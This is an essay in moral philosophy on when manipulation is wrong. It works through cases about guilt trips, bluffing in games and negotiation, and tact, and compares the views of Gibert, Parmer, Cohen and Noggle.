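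A lie can do worse than honesty if people discover it. Suppose an honest talk would keep 50 out of 100 women in Tonya's position away, and a lie would keep 60 away at first. If one in five of those 60 finds out and goes back, only 48 stay away, and the 12 who went back have also lost a friend they could trust.

Tonya might also have given Irving permission to manipulate her. If she told him when she moved in, "Say whatever you have to if I start talking about going back," she waived at least part of her claim not to be manipulated by him, and there may be no wrong left to outweigh if his tactics are mild. Renzo's argument then loses much of its force, because the plan is partly hers. But her permission would hardly cover making her doubt her sanity, and it may no longer hold if she calmly withdraws it a week later.

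Without such permission, Irving owes Tonya the truth about what he did as soon as telling her would not send her back into danger. He should correct what he made her believe, or she may feel guilty towards his sister for years. He can apologise for how he treated her without apologising for wanting her to stay. He has no right to expect thanks or to treat his success as a licence to steer her next decision. If she is angry, that is reasonable. Parmer observes that people commonly complain about manipulation itself, and "you manipulated me" is a fair complaint even if Tonya is glad to be alive and says she would have done the same.

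### More and less manipulative

To judge whether manipulation is proportionate, we need a way to tell how serious it is. Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea, who write about manipulation in politics and public policy, set two conditions for influence to be free of manipulation. The influencer must offer reasons that he thinks support the conclusion, and he must intend to give relevant and truthful information without hiding anything that bears on his intentions. Influence is more manipulative the further it departs from these conditions.

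They propose a hypothetical disclosure test to measure the distance. The test is how embarrassed the influencer would be to say honestly what he was doing and why, and whether the target would feel manipulated on hearing it. They designed it for cases in which the influencer gives no reasons, such as when he arranges food on a shelf. A café could happily announce that it puts fruit at eye level because it wants customers to eat well, but a supermarket would be less happy to announce that it sells its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder.

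The test also applies easily to Irving. He could say "I exaggerated how upset my sister would be because I was afraid he would kill you," though it would be uncomfortable. It would be far worse to say "I made you doubt your own mind so that you would depend on me." Saying "I made you feel guilty because I wanted noodles" would be slightly embarrassing, and it shows that a trivial aim can make even a mild tactic hard to defend.

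Embarrassment is a rough measure because a shameless person feels none, while a scrupulous person feels it even about planning a surprise party. Asking about the target's reaction partly corrects for this, but a target who likes the result may not mind a method that she should mind. The test is also much better at detecting trickery than pressure. If Irving openly threatens never to speak to Tonya again, he has nothing left to disclose, yet the threat may be harder on her than a small lie.

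Dowding and Oprea add two criteria for comparing cases. One is whether the influence is more manipulative than the likely alternative. They have public policies in mind, but the same question arises for Tonya. Without Irving's guilt trip, she would not have been left to think in peace, because her partner was ringing every night. This supports Irving only up to a point, because blocking the calls with her agreement would have reduced the manipulation without adding any.

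The other criterion is symmetry, which means judging similar influence by the same standards whoever uses it. Suppose Tonya's mother thinks that marriages should last, and uses the same guilt trip to get her to go back. If Irving condemns this, he has to point to a relevant difference, such as the violence or Tonya's own decision to leave. Believing he is on the right side is not enough, because her mother believes that she is too.

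They also suggest that when autonomy conflicts with welfare, the target's own view of how much each matters should decide. People differ widely in how much manipulation they would accept to avoid a bad outcome. The rule is sensible for a friend, who often knows how much the target would accept, but it gives less guidance when the manipulation affects third parties. Tonya's father may value his independence above his safety, but his driving also endangers other drivers, who have not agreed to the risk.

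### Does balancing settle anything?

Nobody can put a number on how wrong a guilt trip is, or on how much wrong a week of safety would justify. Ross acknowledged this problem for duties in general. He thought we can be certain that promises count, but never certain what we should do when duties conflict, and he borrowed Aristotle's remark that such decisions rest with perception. A critic may reply that a theory is uninformative if it leaves these decisions to perception.

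Balancing moral reasons without numbers still rules out many choices. If two methods are equally likely to work, Irving has to choose the less manipulative one. The choice is harder when the more manipulative method is noticeably more likely to work. People disagree about such cases, but a rule that always gives a definite answer is no improvement if some of its answers are terrible. People also disagree about breaking promises for the sake of strangers, and few of them conclude that promises are either absolute or worthless.

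The worry about self-serving judgment is more serious. A manipulator decides for himself whether his manipulation is justified, usually in secret. He often cannot consult his target, the one person who could correct him, because telling her would spoil the attempt. He is likely to overestimate how well he understands her and underestimate what an honest conversation could do. If he also wants the outcome for himself, he will find it easy to believe that she needs it. Suppose Irving is in love with Tonya. Everything he did that evening may still have been permissible, but he has much more reason to distrust his conclusion that it was.

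This worry concerns how people should make decisions. It gives no reason to discount the lives and interests that manipulation could protect. Sunstein suggests that, if welfare is what matters, we can see the norm against manipulation as a rule of thumb that serves people better than judging each case afresh. That is a good reason for most of us to be stricter in practice than the balance of reasons requires, especially when we stand to gain. But a rule of thumb can have exceptions, and someone who suspects his own motives can seek advice rather than follow it blindly. Irving could ask his sister, who has no romantic motive, whether she can think of another way to keep Tonya there until morning.

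## Negotiation, games and courtrooms: manipulation under shared rules

If you bluff a friend at poker, you owe her no apology, and showing her your cards would not have been morally better. This is probably because she gave up any claim not to be tricked in this way when she sat down to play, so the bluff did her no wrong that needed to be outweighed.

In a 2014 essay on the moral status of manipulation, Marcia Baron takes a mixed view, on which manipulation is pro tanto wrong unless the situation cancels the presumption against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of this exception, such as misdirection in sport and playing on the audience's emotions in drama.

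On this view, a person first checks whether the situation cancels the presumption against manipulation, and weighs reasons only if it does not. A chess player who sets a trap for her opponent needs no justification. If she sends him a false message that his car is being towed, the game does not cancel the presumption against that lie, and she needs a reason as good as getting him out of a burning building. The view fits most people's judgments well, but it is incomplete without an account of why a game cancels the presumption.

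### Gibert's three cases

Sophie Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues that there was never a presumption that manipulation is wrong, so there is nothing to cancel. In one of her cases, a businesswoman heaps reverential praise on the man she is negotiating with, because playing to his ego will make him a worse negotiator. In another, a basketball player taunts her opponent about playing it safe, so that he will try something risky and fail. In a third, a lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness, hoping the witness will win over the jury. Gibert gives similar examples from shops.

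Gibert sets up these cases so that nobody suffers substantial harm or loses anything else we would ordinarily think they had a right to. The only effect is that someone reasons worse than they otherwise would have. Her intuition is that this isn't even pro tanto wrong.

If Gibert is correct, most philosophers are mistaken about what makes manipulation wrong. They hold what she calls the Reasoning View, that manipulation is wrong because it impairs or circumvents the target's practical reasoning, or influences it non-rationally. On Gibert's alternative, the Reductive View, manipulating someone is wrong if, only if and because it influences his reasoning, other than by giving him more reasons, in a way that infringes one of his other rights against interference. Suppose the businesswoman digs up something sensitive about the man's past, so that he is too ashamed to negotiate well. Gibert agrees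 that this is wrong. On the Reductive View, it must be wrong because it infringes a right such as privacy. The damage to his reasoning can't explain the wrong, because the flattery also damaged his reasoning and was innocent.

Baron and Gibert can agree about the basketball player, but they disagree when somebody uses a similar tactic outside a game. Baron would say that the presumption against manipulation applies again, while Gibert has to identify a right that the manipulator has infringed.

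### Molly, Sue and Tom

Molly and Sue are friends, and both want to go out with Tom. Molly tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men. This is true, but Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Molly seems to have manipulated and wronged Tom. Gibert's explanation is that Tom has a right not to be misled.

Parmer objects that this is ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of our rights against interference that would imply a right not to be misled. He adds that any such theory would have the "Herculean task" of forbidding us to mislead people while allowing us to manipulate them. The first objection seems too harsh, since people believed in a duty not to mislead each other long before philosophers wrote about manipulation.

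A more serious difficulty is that a right not to be misled would also condemn much of what happens in games. A basketball player who fakes a pass misleads her opponent, and so does a negotiator who offers insincere praise. Gibert could say that the people misled waived the right by taking part. But then she needs to explain how taking part can waive a right, and her critics can use the same explanation to show why the manipulation was innocent.

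Parmer also points to the common complaint "you manipulated me". On the Reductive View, people who say this are always mistaken about what was wrong. Either some other right of theirs was at stake or they have no complaint. Someone who calls Molly both manipulative and self-centred would be wrong about the first word. Gibert has to explain why so many people make this mistake.

Her partial answer is that "manipulative" might describe how someone infringed a right, just as we can complain that a thief was sneaky without supposing that sneakiness is what makes theft wrong. This works for Tom if he has a right not to be misled. It works less well for someone whose friend has guilt-tripped him into going to a restaurant he dislikes. He has a minor complaint, but it is hard to name any right the friend infringed except a right not to be manipulated.

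Gibert thinks an advantage of her view is that we could stop arguing about how to define manipulation and ask directly which rights people have. Parmer doubts that we can separate the two questions so neatly. If manipulation turned out to have an essential feature that wrongs its target, people would have a right against manipulation itself, and we could not list people's rights without knowing whether it has such a feature.

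In *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025), Renzo also criticises Gibert's view. Renzo thinks manipulation is wrong because it turns someone's own reasoning against him. If so, Tom has a complaint that doesn't depend on a separate right not to be misled, because he was trying to work out whether to ask Sue out and Molly used that effort to keep him away from Sue. Renzo's account also covers the guilt trip. But it would count the basketball player's taunt as wrong too, because she makes her opponent's judgment serve her team. His account therefore handles Molly's case better than Gibert's does, but to permit the taunt it needs a further claim, most obviously that something about the game cancels the wrong.

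### Are the cases really innocent?

Parmer first doubts that the three cases are as innocent as Gibert thinks. People who know these fields disagree about such tactics. Some writers on negotiation hold that the parties should look for an agreement that satisfies both and should not bluff or mislead each other. Parmer expects these writers would also reject playing to someone's ego.

Critics have long attacked "zealous advocacy", the idea that lawyers should serve their clients by any legal means. American judges can exclude even relevant evidence if it poses a serious risk of misleading the jury, and the American Bar Association requires lawyers to be candid with the court.

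Referees penalise American football players for unsportsmanlike conduct and rugby players for faking injuries, and people commonly criticise athletes for trash talk and diving. Gibert mentions a chess player who picks her teeth to distract her opponent, and says that nobody could sanction her for it. Parmer answers that her opponent could still accuse her of not playing fair. The opponent may prefer to keep quiet, because the tactic is meant to make him lose his composure.

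All this weakens Gibert's cases but doesn't refute them. Most of the rules Parmer cites prohibit deception or cheating, and a lawyer who calls an honest and likeable expert breaks none of them. Critics might also object to a tactic for reasons Gibert can accept, for example that a charming witness who helps the wrong side win deprives the other client of something he had a right to.

The courtroom also differs from the other two cases because the lawyer manipulates jurors, who aren't competing with anyone, whereas the basketball player manipulates an opponent who came to compete with her. The court summoned the jurors, they have sworn to decide on the evidence, and they can't try to influence the lawyer in return. Even if the two lawyers have accepted rough tactics from each other, neither can release the other from what both owe the jury. If choosing the charismatic expert is permissible,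 it is probably because every expert has some personality and jurors know that each side picks its own experts.

### Conventions that exempt the players

Parmer then supposes for the sake of argument that the tactics in all three cases are permissible. He thinks manipulation could still be wrong by default, because the conventions of a competitive activity can make an exception for its participants. By taking part, they give up the claim they would otherwise have against each other not to be manipulated. Parmer says they "forfeit" this claim, but "waive" is the better word, since joining a game isn't wrong.

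Such a convention needs a justification, and Parmer looks for one in some good that the activity produces for everyone. He gives an example from defenders of zealous advocacy, though he does not endorse it. If lawyers had to disclose any evidence they found that damaged their own case, they would have a reason not to investigate too thoroughly, and their opponents would have less reason to look for the evidence themselves. If lawyers may keep quiet, both sides investigate harder, and the court may end up with more evidence overall, even though each side presents only what helps it. The shared good is more obvious in games, because bluffing and misdirection are a large part of what makes many of them fun.

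We already accept exemptions like this for worse things than manipulation. Knocking someone unconscious is normally a serious wrong, but a boxer may do it in the ring. Nobody concludes from this that knocking people out is morally neutral, and Parmer argues that Gibert's cases give us no more reason to think manipulation is morally neutral.

That seems right, but it shows only that manipulation could be wrong by default. We have other grounds for thinking that punching people outside the ring is wrong, chiefly that it hurts them. Someone who thinks manipulation is neutral can reply that the basketball player needs no exemption because manipulation isn't wrong by default. The boxing comparison stops the three cases from counting against the presumption, but support for the presumption has to come from examples like Molly's.

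Gibert anticipates the appeal to conventions and argues that the permission would be strangely selective. If the man in the negotiation had permitted others to make his reasoning worse, they could do so in any way they liked, including by shaming him about his past, which they plainly may not do. So defenders of the convention must say that he permits only the ways that don't infringe his other rights, and Gibert finds it mysterious that joining a negotiation should give exactly that permission.

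Parmer doesn't find this puzzling, because permissions usually work this way. Letting a guest into your house doesn't give him permission to break your door, so if he breaks it, you can complain about the damage but not about trespass. Similarly, the man in the negotiation can complain that the woman violated his privacy, but not that she manipulated him.

This explains the shameful secret, but it goes too far, because it implies that nobody in a game can ever object to a tactic simply because it is manipulative. Suppose a basketball player taunts her opponent about his brother's recent death, and he plays badly as a result. She has not violated his privacy, since the death was in all the newspapers, but he is entitled to object.

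Boxing suggests a better answer. Boxers give up their claim against punches above the belt but not below it, so a boxer who takes a low blow can still object to it as a punch, without having to find some other right that it infringed. Similarly, players can accept the kinds of manipulation that belong to their game and no others. The conventions of each activity set the limits of this permission, so we have to examine each activity to find them. Parmer accepts that much of this work remains to be done.

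### Is bargaining like poker?

Parmer calls these tactics controversial even though he says that a convention permits them. He suggests that people who argue about such tactics are often arguing about which conventions a field ought to have. Writers on business have been arguing about this since at least 1968, when Albert Carr published *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* in the *Harvard Business Review*.

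Carr compared business to poker. Poker players deceive each other and ignore the claims of friendship during a hand, and nobody thinks less of them for it. He thought that executives likewise play by the rules of business rather than those of private life. He quoted the British statesman Henry Taylor, who said that a falsehood is no longer one when everybody understands that nobody expects the truth. But Carr thought that even poker has ethical limits. He considered a player who marks the cards a cheat, and one who unnerves the others with loud talk or gets them drunk unethical even if he breaks no rule. He might also have objected to Gibert's basketball player.

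Taylor's remark applies only where everybody does understand, and in business people often don't. Poker players choose to play and know what they stand to lose, but a company's customers and employees may not realise that anyone thinks they are playing a game.

Alan Strudler defended bluffing on narrower grounds in *On the Ethics of Deception in Negotiation* (1995). He focused on lies about one's reservation price, the worst price at which one would still make the deal. A seller who reveals hers to a buyer she can't trust can expect him to offer only that. Strudler argued that misstating it can benefit both sides, because it lets people who don't trust each other approach an agreement without exposing themselves to exploitation. This argument is better than Carr's because it identifies what the convention is good for and doesn't extend to every lie that might be profitable.

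In later work on manipulation, quoted in the encyclopedia, Strudler says that a person is manipulated if their behaviour changes through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". A successful bluff fits this description even between experts. The buyer knows that sellers bluff, but he doesn't know that this seller is bluffing now, and if he did, the bluff wouldn't work. So a bluff is still manipulation when both sides accept bluffing, though the shared convention may keep it from being wrong.

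In *When People Are the Means* (2001), the legal scholar Jonathan Cohen argued that negotiators owe each other respect. Each needs the other to get what he wants, which makes it easy to forget that the other is a person and not just an obstacle or a tool. Parmer mentions one of Cohen's examples, in which a negotiator does someone a small favour so that she will feel indebted when they get to the real stakes.

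The favour is a useful test of the comparison with poker. A favour works because it seems to come from outside the contest. The recipient takes it for kindness and isn't on her guard, because she doesn't know that the bargaining has begun, but everyone knows that a bluff about price is a move in a negotiation. One can therefore agree with Cohen that negotiators owe each other respect and still think that bluffing is permissible, since treating someone as a competent bargainer is a way of respecting him, provided that he is one.

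### Selling a house

Suppose Tonya is selling her house and Irving wants to buy it. She would accept as little as $380,000 and he would pay up to $420,000, so they are bargaining over how to divide $40,000. If both were completely open, they might settle on $400,000. Suppose each of the following tactics, used on its own, would get Tonya $410,000 instead.

| Tonya's tactic | Do both sides accept it? | Is it wrong? |
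|---|---|---|
| She asks for $450,000, expecting to come down | Yes | No |
| She says she couldn't take less than $410,000 | Yes, if both know how people haggle | No |
| She praises Irving's eye for old houses | Yes, within limits | No |
| She cooks him lunch so that he will feel indebted | People disagree | Slightly |
| She invents a rival bidder | No | Yes |

Irving pays an extra $10,000 in every row, so the harm to him cannot explain why some of these tactics are wrong and others aren't.

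A high asking price is manipulative on many definitions, because it exploits the influence of the first number people hear. But the tactic is openly taught. Teaching slides published by AMWA (2015) recommend a high first offer, partly because it leaves room for large concessions, which make the seller look flexible and encourage the buyer to give something in return. The slides also include advice for the other side, which can resist the tactic by planning its own offer in advance.

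The second and fifth tactics both involve a false statement, but Irving has no reason to take Tonya's word about her lowest price. He knows that she gains by exaggerating, and he can test her claim by offering $395,000 and waiting. The American Bar Association acknowledges this convention in a comment to its model rules, noting that people in a negotiation ordinarily do not treat a party's claims about what it would settle for as statements of fact.

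Buyers rely on a seller's report of another bid, and honest sellers need them to. If sellers were free to invent rival bidders, buyers would soon ignore every such report, and sellers who really had another offer could no longer use it. Neither buyers nor sellers have a reason to want a convention that allows invented bids.

The hypothetical disclosure test that Dowding and Oprea (2024) propose in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* can help sort such tactics, but it needs adjusting for negotiations. Tonya can't reveal a bluff while she is making it, though she could reveal the general practice. Irving probably wouldn't mind if she told him beforehand not to take her early remarks about price too seriously, but she could hardly tell him that she sometimes makes up other buyers.

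What Tonya may keep to herself also depends on what she and Irving are doing together. Breakey describes a discussion in which Anna avoids mentioning some facts to Bob because she expects them to mislead him. He argues that she wrongs Bob by disrespecting his autonomy, even if everything she says is accurate and she believes her conclusion is true. But he thinks similar behaviour can be acceptable in other contexts, and in a negotiation it often seems to be. If a similar house nearby sold for $385,000 last month, Tonya need not mention it, since Irving can look up the price and knows that doing so is his job. But she should tell him about damp behind the wardrobe, which he can't see.

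Irving may be disappointed if Tonya admits after the sale that she would have taken $380,000, but he has no grounds for complaint. He can fairly ask for his $10,000 back if she admits that there was no other bidder.

### People who are new, weak or unable to leave

So far Irving has known how people haggle. Suppose instead that this is his first house, and he believes people who say they can't take less. He can't have waived his claim not to be tricked about this, because he had no idea that it was at stake. Parmer thinks it plausible that conventions of tough bargaining exist in much of the "WEIRD" world (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies). But even where nearly everybody knows such a convention, someone who doesn't know it can't have waived that claim.

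Tonya does not have to teach Irving to bargain. But if she notices that he takes her literally, she should either stop making false statements about her price or tell him that the price she states is only her opening position. Either is a small burden. If he has an experienced agent, she can leave the matter to the agent.

Lack of skill, unlike lack of knowledge, is not grounds for complaint about a chess trap or a bluff in haggling. But the stakes in a negotiation can be higher than in a game, since someone who negotiates her salary badly may be paid less for years. The other side may also have had far more practice. A recruiter may negotiate a hundred salaries a year, some of them with graduates who have never negotiated one. Reilly, in *Resistance Is Not Futile*, calls the ability to influence and persuade a core competency for people who work in law or business.

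Suppose the graduate would accept $52,000 and the company would pay her up to $65,000. The convention that both may bluff about their limits still helps her, because without it she would have to admit that she would take $52,000, and would probably get only that. So the recruiter is allowed to say that he was hoping to stay under $55,000. He is not allowed to say that nobody in the job has ever earned more than $55,000 if several people have. She can't check this, and a convention that allowed it would give her nothing in return, because she has no comparable secrets about the company's pay.

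Taking part in a negotiation or game waives a person's claim not to be manipulated only if they could have stayed out. Poker players can go home, but a tenant who will be homeless on Friday has to negotiate with whoever has a flat. An employee whose visa depends on her present job has to negotiate with her current boss if she wants a raise. David Hume made a similar point about consent to government. He argued that a man carried onto a ship asleep does not accept the captain's authority by staying on board when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

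Some tactics are still permissible with people who can't leave. Certain conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, bind us whether or not we agreed to them, because they are fair and everyone is better off with them. A divorcing couple must divide their property somehow, and each may open with a high claim if both have lawyers who expect it. But when someone had no real choice about taking part, we can't defend a tactic by saying that she accepted it. We have to show that the convention allowing it is fair to her, and fewer tactics will meet that standard. A landlord may ask the tenant for slightly more than he expects to get, since she can make a lower offer and he can accept it. If he brings up Friday every time she hesitates, he is using a fear that she never agreed to make part of the negotiation, and she can fairly complain that he manipulated her.

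## The view that manipulation is not wrong in itself

Shared rules can make a bluff at poker innocent, but most of social life has no such rules. When a host quietly puts a nervous guest at ease, they haven't agreed to any rules, yet it is hard to object to what the host does. Shlomo Cohen thinks much manipulation is like this. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) takes the morally neutral view that manipulation is often bad but not inherently bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a stronger remark from the book, that manipulation is "not even typically bad". Cohen thinks it seems bad only because the most extreme examples are.

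Gibert reaches a similar conclusion by asking which of the target's other rights a manipulator infringes. Cohen starts from the concept of manipulation instead.

### Operating a person like a machine

Philosophers have mostly tried to define manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that this makes little sense because argument and other kinds of influence are so often mixed. A friend who gives you excellent reasons to see a doctor may also pick a quiet moment, look worried and mention your children. Few people would call that manipulation. But if she rehearses the worried look and brings up the children every time you hesitate, at some point we begin to see her as operating you like a machine. Cohen calls this metaphor "mechanification" and thinks it is part of the concept of manipulation. The word comes from the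 Latin for "hand", and people still speak of manipulating heavy machinery.

No single fact about an influence makes us see it as manipulation. Cohen therefore treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which has a list of criteria, none of which every instance has to meet. Games are the usual example. Many games have winners, involve several players or require skill, but each of these features is missing from some games. The more criteria an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

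Cohen lists ten criteria. Two are the kind and intensity of the manipulator's intention. The other eight are whether he gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts her rational control, conceals what he is doing, affects her in ways she doesn't want, acts for his own sake, makes her a pawn in a larger plan, and influences her where people would not expect it.

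Iago meets nearly all of these, but a shrewd beggar, one of Cohen's examples, meets fewer. The beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, and only then asks the father for money. The father is in no hurry, his hand is already in his pocket, and his children are watching. The beggar has planned all this and uses the father's embarrassment. But the father often gives to charity, and he acts on his own values when he gives this time.

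The list helps explain why people agree about Iago and argue about the beggar. It also creates a difficulty for Cohen's moral argument, which needs examples that are both manipulation and innocent. If there is no definition and we have to rely on how an act strikes us, a critic can accept that an example is innocent but say it doesn't strike him as manipulation.

### Is there something wrong in every case?

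In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), Cohen argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong because no relevant wrong-making feature is present in every case. The features he mentions are deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy.

Examples of manipulation without deception are easy to find. In one from Cohen, a man needs a favour from a woman who will do almost anything for people who flatter her, so he praises her at every opportunity, but only for things he really admires. In another, from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a person wants to jump the queue for a photocopier and asks to go first "because I have to make some copies". This is true but gives no reason to let him go first, since everyone in the queue has copies to make. Research found that it worked as well as saying he was in a rush.

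These examples don't yet support the conclusion. The flatterer tells no lies, but he exploits the woman's weakness for praise, and that may be wrong too. Different cases of manipulation may be wrong for different reasons, as with trickery and pressure. Suppose, to simplify, that an influence is manipulation whenever it has at least two of the three features Cohen mentions: deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy. No single feature would then be common to all manipulation, but every case would have at least two features that count against it.

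Cohen could reply that manipulation as such would still not be what is wrong, because deception would make the act wrong in one case and exploitation in another. That is a fair point about what explains the wrongness, but manipulation can be pro tanto wrong even if the reason against it varies from case to case.

Features that are not wrong individually can also be wrong in combination. It is no great wrong to not greet a colleague one morning, forget to invite him to lunch, or laugh when he mispronounces a word. But if the whole office does these things to him every day for a year, they are bullying him. Manipulation might be wrong in the same way, though this helps Cohen's critics less than it first appears to. Bullying is wrong because the slights are so numerous, whereas an influence can count as manipulation on Cohen's account while meeting only some of his criteria, and those weakly.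 It would be a remarkable coincidence if influences always became wrong exactly when they began to count as manipulation.

Cohen needs at least one example of manipulation with nothing wrong in it. The best one in his first chapter is about Michael, who advises Rachel to stop looking for a job and take a master's degree until the market improves. The advice is excellent, and Michael intends to follow it himself. But he has noticed that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he gives his advice with a straight face and in a flat voice to keep her from suspecting that he has the same plan.

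If Michael manipulates Rachel, the manipulation is about as innocent as it could be. She gets good reasons and can act on them, and he has no ulterior motive. Cohen points out that we have no general duty to disclose our intentions to other people, which counters the objection that Michael deceives Rachel by hiding his enthusiasm.

It isn't clear that Michael manipulates Rachel. Many people would say that he is being tactful. Those who do call it manipulation probably feel that he is handling her, and she might complain about exactly that if she found out. A convincing counterexample would have to be clearly manipulation, and whatever made it manipulation would have to give the target nothing to complain about. It isn't obvious that Michael's case meets both conditions.

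### Is treating someone like a machine always disrespectful?

Cohen's own theory also suggests that every case of manipulation might involve operating a person like a machine. A Kantian could say that this is what makes every case wrong, because people deserve more respect.

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, rejects this objection. He denies that manipulators must disrespect people by treating them as objects. He argues that treating people as rational can involve some soft power, and that in play we influence each other respectfully without treating each other as rational at all. He also thinks that manipulation is often essential to being polite and to protecting people's privacy.

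The most persuasive part of this answer is its appeal to politeness. Suppose a colleague at lunch starts asking Tonya about her divorce, and Irving knocks over the salt and fusses over it until the conversation moves on. Irving has operated the colleague in a fairly literal sense, by doing something he knew would redirect the man's attention. But he has also spared him an awkward moment, a consideration nobody shows a machine. The metaphor of operating someone like a machine fits both Irving and Iago, so an act can fit it without being disrespectful.

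A critic could still say that the colleague has a very slight complaint, because Irving decided for him what he would talk about. This is hard to refute, but the same complaint would apply to anyone who openly changes the subject, and few people think that doing so needs a justification.

### Manipulation as a social lubricant

Something can be bad without being wrong. A surgeon who has to hurt a patient does nothing wrong, but the pain is still bad, and she should spare him as much of it as she can. Someone could therefore agree with Cohen that manipulation isn't always pro tanto wrong and still think there is always something bad about it.

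Cohen has a separate argument against this. He calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, overcome psychological barriers and understand each other when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. For example, two friends have stopped speaking after a quarrel. Telling each that they ought to make up will probably make them defensive and angrier, but if you casually mention to each something kind that the other really did say, they may ring each other within a week. Cohen thinks this sort of manipulation is so common and so important to a good life that it is, in words the encyclopedia quotes, "implausible to view manipulation as bad at its core".

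Cohen (2025), in *On Manipulation in Politics*, extends the argument to whole societies. He thinks that even a political utopia, if realistic about human beings, would keep some manipulation for purposes such as mobilising people, negotiating and maintaining stability. Manipulation can also aid rational persuasion. A candidate who opens with a joke about the local football team gives a hostile audience no reason to vote for her, but they may then listen to her figures on hospital waiting times.

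One objection is that something can be bad even if we depend on it. We need pain because it warns us of injuries, and people born unable to feel it often hurt themselves badly, but we still think pain is bad. Similarly, manipulation might be something regrettable that imperfect people can't do without.

It helps to ask whether we would replace manipulation with something else that worked equally well. We would gladly exchange pain for an equally effective painless alarm. Likewise, a parent who keeps the family together at Christmas by sulking whenever anyone mentions leaving early should prefer that the children stay because they want to. But we would be less willing to exchange tact for openness. If the host told his guest, "You look nervous, and there is no need to be," he would be honest, but she would be mortified. Better wording would not solve this, because part of the host's kindness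 is leaving her nervousness unmentioned.

Cohen's argument therefore works for tact, provided that tact is sometimes manipulation. One class of harmless cases is enough to refute the claim that manipulation is always bad. To show that manipulation isn't typically bad, we would also have to know how much of it resembles the host's tact and how much resembles the sulking.

### Noggle's Mistake Account

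Noggle's 2025 book gives a unifying definition of manipulation, which he calls the Mistake Account. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he outlines it as the view that manipulating people means influencing them by getting them to make a mistake.

The mistake can be of two kinds. A trickster gets his target to adopt a faulty mental state, much as in Noggle's 1996 account. Someone who uses pressure gets his target to choose akratically, or against her own better judgment. When Irving nags Tonya about the restaurant, she may still think on balance that she should hold out for the one she prefers, but she gives in because the nagging is unpleasant now and the better meal is two hours away. Counting both as mistakes solves a problem for earlier definitions by identifying something that trickery and pressure have in common.

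It also suggests why manipulation is bad. Noggle observes in the encyclopedia that if manipulation is relevantly similar to something we condemn on independent grounds, we will probably want to say it is wrong for similar reasons. Nearly everyone wants to avoid mistakes. If manipulation always works by causing one, there is always a reason against it, even when the mistake turns out to be lucky. A salesman who frightens you into buying a fire alarm by exaggerating the risk has distorted your judgment, even if your kitchen later catches fire.

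The account needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. In 1996 Noggle used the manipulator's own standards. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* points out that this avoids difficult debates about autonomy and rationality. But suppose a husband sincerely believes that mothers ought to feel guilty about going out to work, and he makes his wife feel guilty every morning. By his standards he is correcting her emotions, so on this view he isn't manipulating her, though most people would say he is. Other philosophers use an objective standard, by which the husband does induce a mistake. But so does anyone who sincerely passes on an unfounded fear, and it seems harsh to call that person a manipulator.

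Cohen objects that some manipulation involves no mistake. In a case he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While you are still discussing it, your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. You now correctly judge that going is better than disappointing them.

This is a good counterexample. Your partner has put pressure on you, and you understand exactly how, but you haven't acted against your better judgment. Noggle could reply that your partner changed your circumstances and didn't manipulate you, since he once limited his theory to manipulators who influence the target directly. But it is natural to say "you manipulated me into this" in such a case, and Cohen reports that Noggle's more recent work includes some indirect influence. In the encyclopedia, Noggle says it remains to be seen whether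 his claim about akratic choice will prove convincing.

The camping trip doesn't support the neutral view, however, because you seem to have a real, though minor, complaint. Your partner used the children to make it harder for you to say no to a decision the two of you were supposed to make together. If that is what was wrong, then manipulation can be wrong without causing a mistake, and the Mistake Account is incomplete.

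### Do Cohen and Noggle disagree about morality?

In 2026 the *Journal of Practical Ethics* arranged a debate between the two philosophers. Gabriel De Marco and Ben Davies, who edited it, explain in *Manipulation: A Debate* (2026) that each philosopher contributes one article presenting his view and another responding to his opponent. They scheduled the four articles for September 2026 and commentaries by four other writers for March 2027.

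Some of the apparent conflict between the two theories may be about what "manipulation" means. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warned that people who implicitly disagree about the meaning risk arguing past each other about the ethics. The nervous guest is a good test because, according to the encyclopedia, Cohen counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social occasion goes better as manipulation.

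Suppose Irving invites Tonya to dinner with a group of old friends, and she is afraid of seeming dull. He seats her beside his kindest friend and asks about her trip to Iceland, because he knows she tells the story well. He never mentions her nerves, and she ends up enjoying herself. Cohen can call this manipulation, since Irving influences Tonya's feelings by quietly working on a vulnerability. On the Mistake Account it isn't manipulation, because her fear was unfounded and Irving has brought her feelings closer to the facts. Neither philosopher has reason to think Irving did something wrong, so here they disagree only about whether to call it manipulation.

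Such disagreements can make two people sound much further apart than they are. Suppose that Irving influences people in 40 ways in a week without arguing or using force, and that two people agree that 30 of these are harmless and 10 are objectionable. If one of them counts 25 as manipulation, including the 10 objectionable ones, and the other counts only those 10, the first will say that most manipulation is harmless and the second will say that all of it is objectionable.

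In a variant of the dinner example, Tonya tells several jokes that Irving finds feeble, and he laughs loudly at all of them. She relaxes, but she goes home thinking that she is funnier than she is. Irving has caused her to make a mistake, so if mistakes are always bad, there is a reason against his laughter, even if its effect on the evening justified it. A defender of the neutral view can say that there is no reason against it.

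| What the influencer does | Manipulation for Cohen? | Manipulation on the Mistake Account? | Anything against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving gets Tonya to talk about Iceland | Yes | No | No |
| Irving laughs at jokes he finds feeble | Probably | Yes | Disputed |
| Your partner asks the children about camping | Yes | No, unless you chose akratically | Yes, a little |
| Iago makes Othello jealous | Yes | Yes | Yes |

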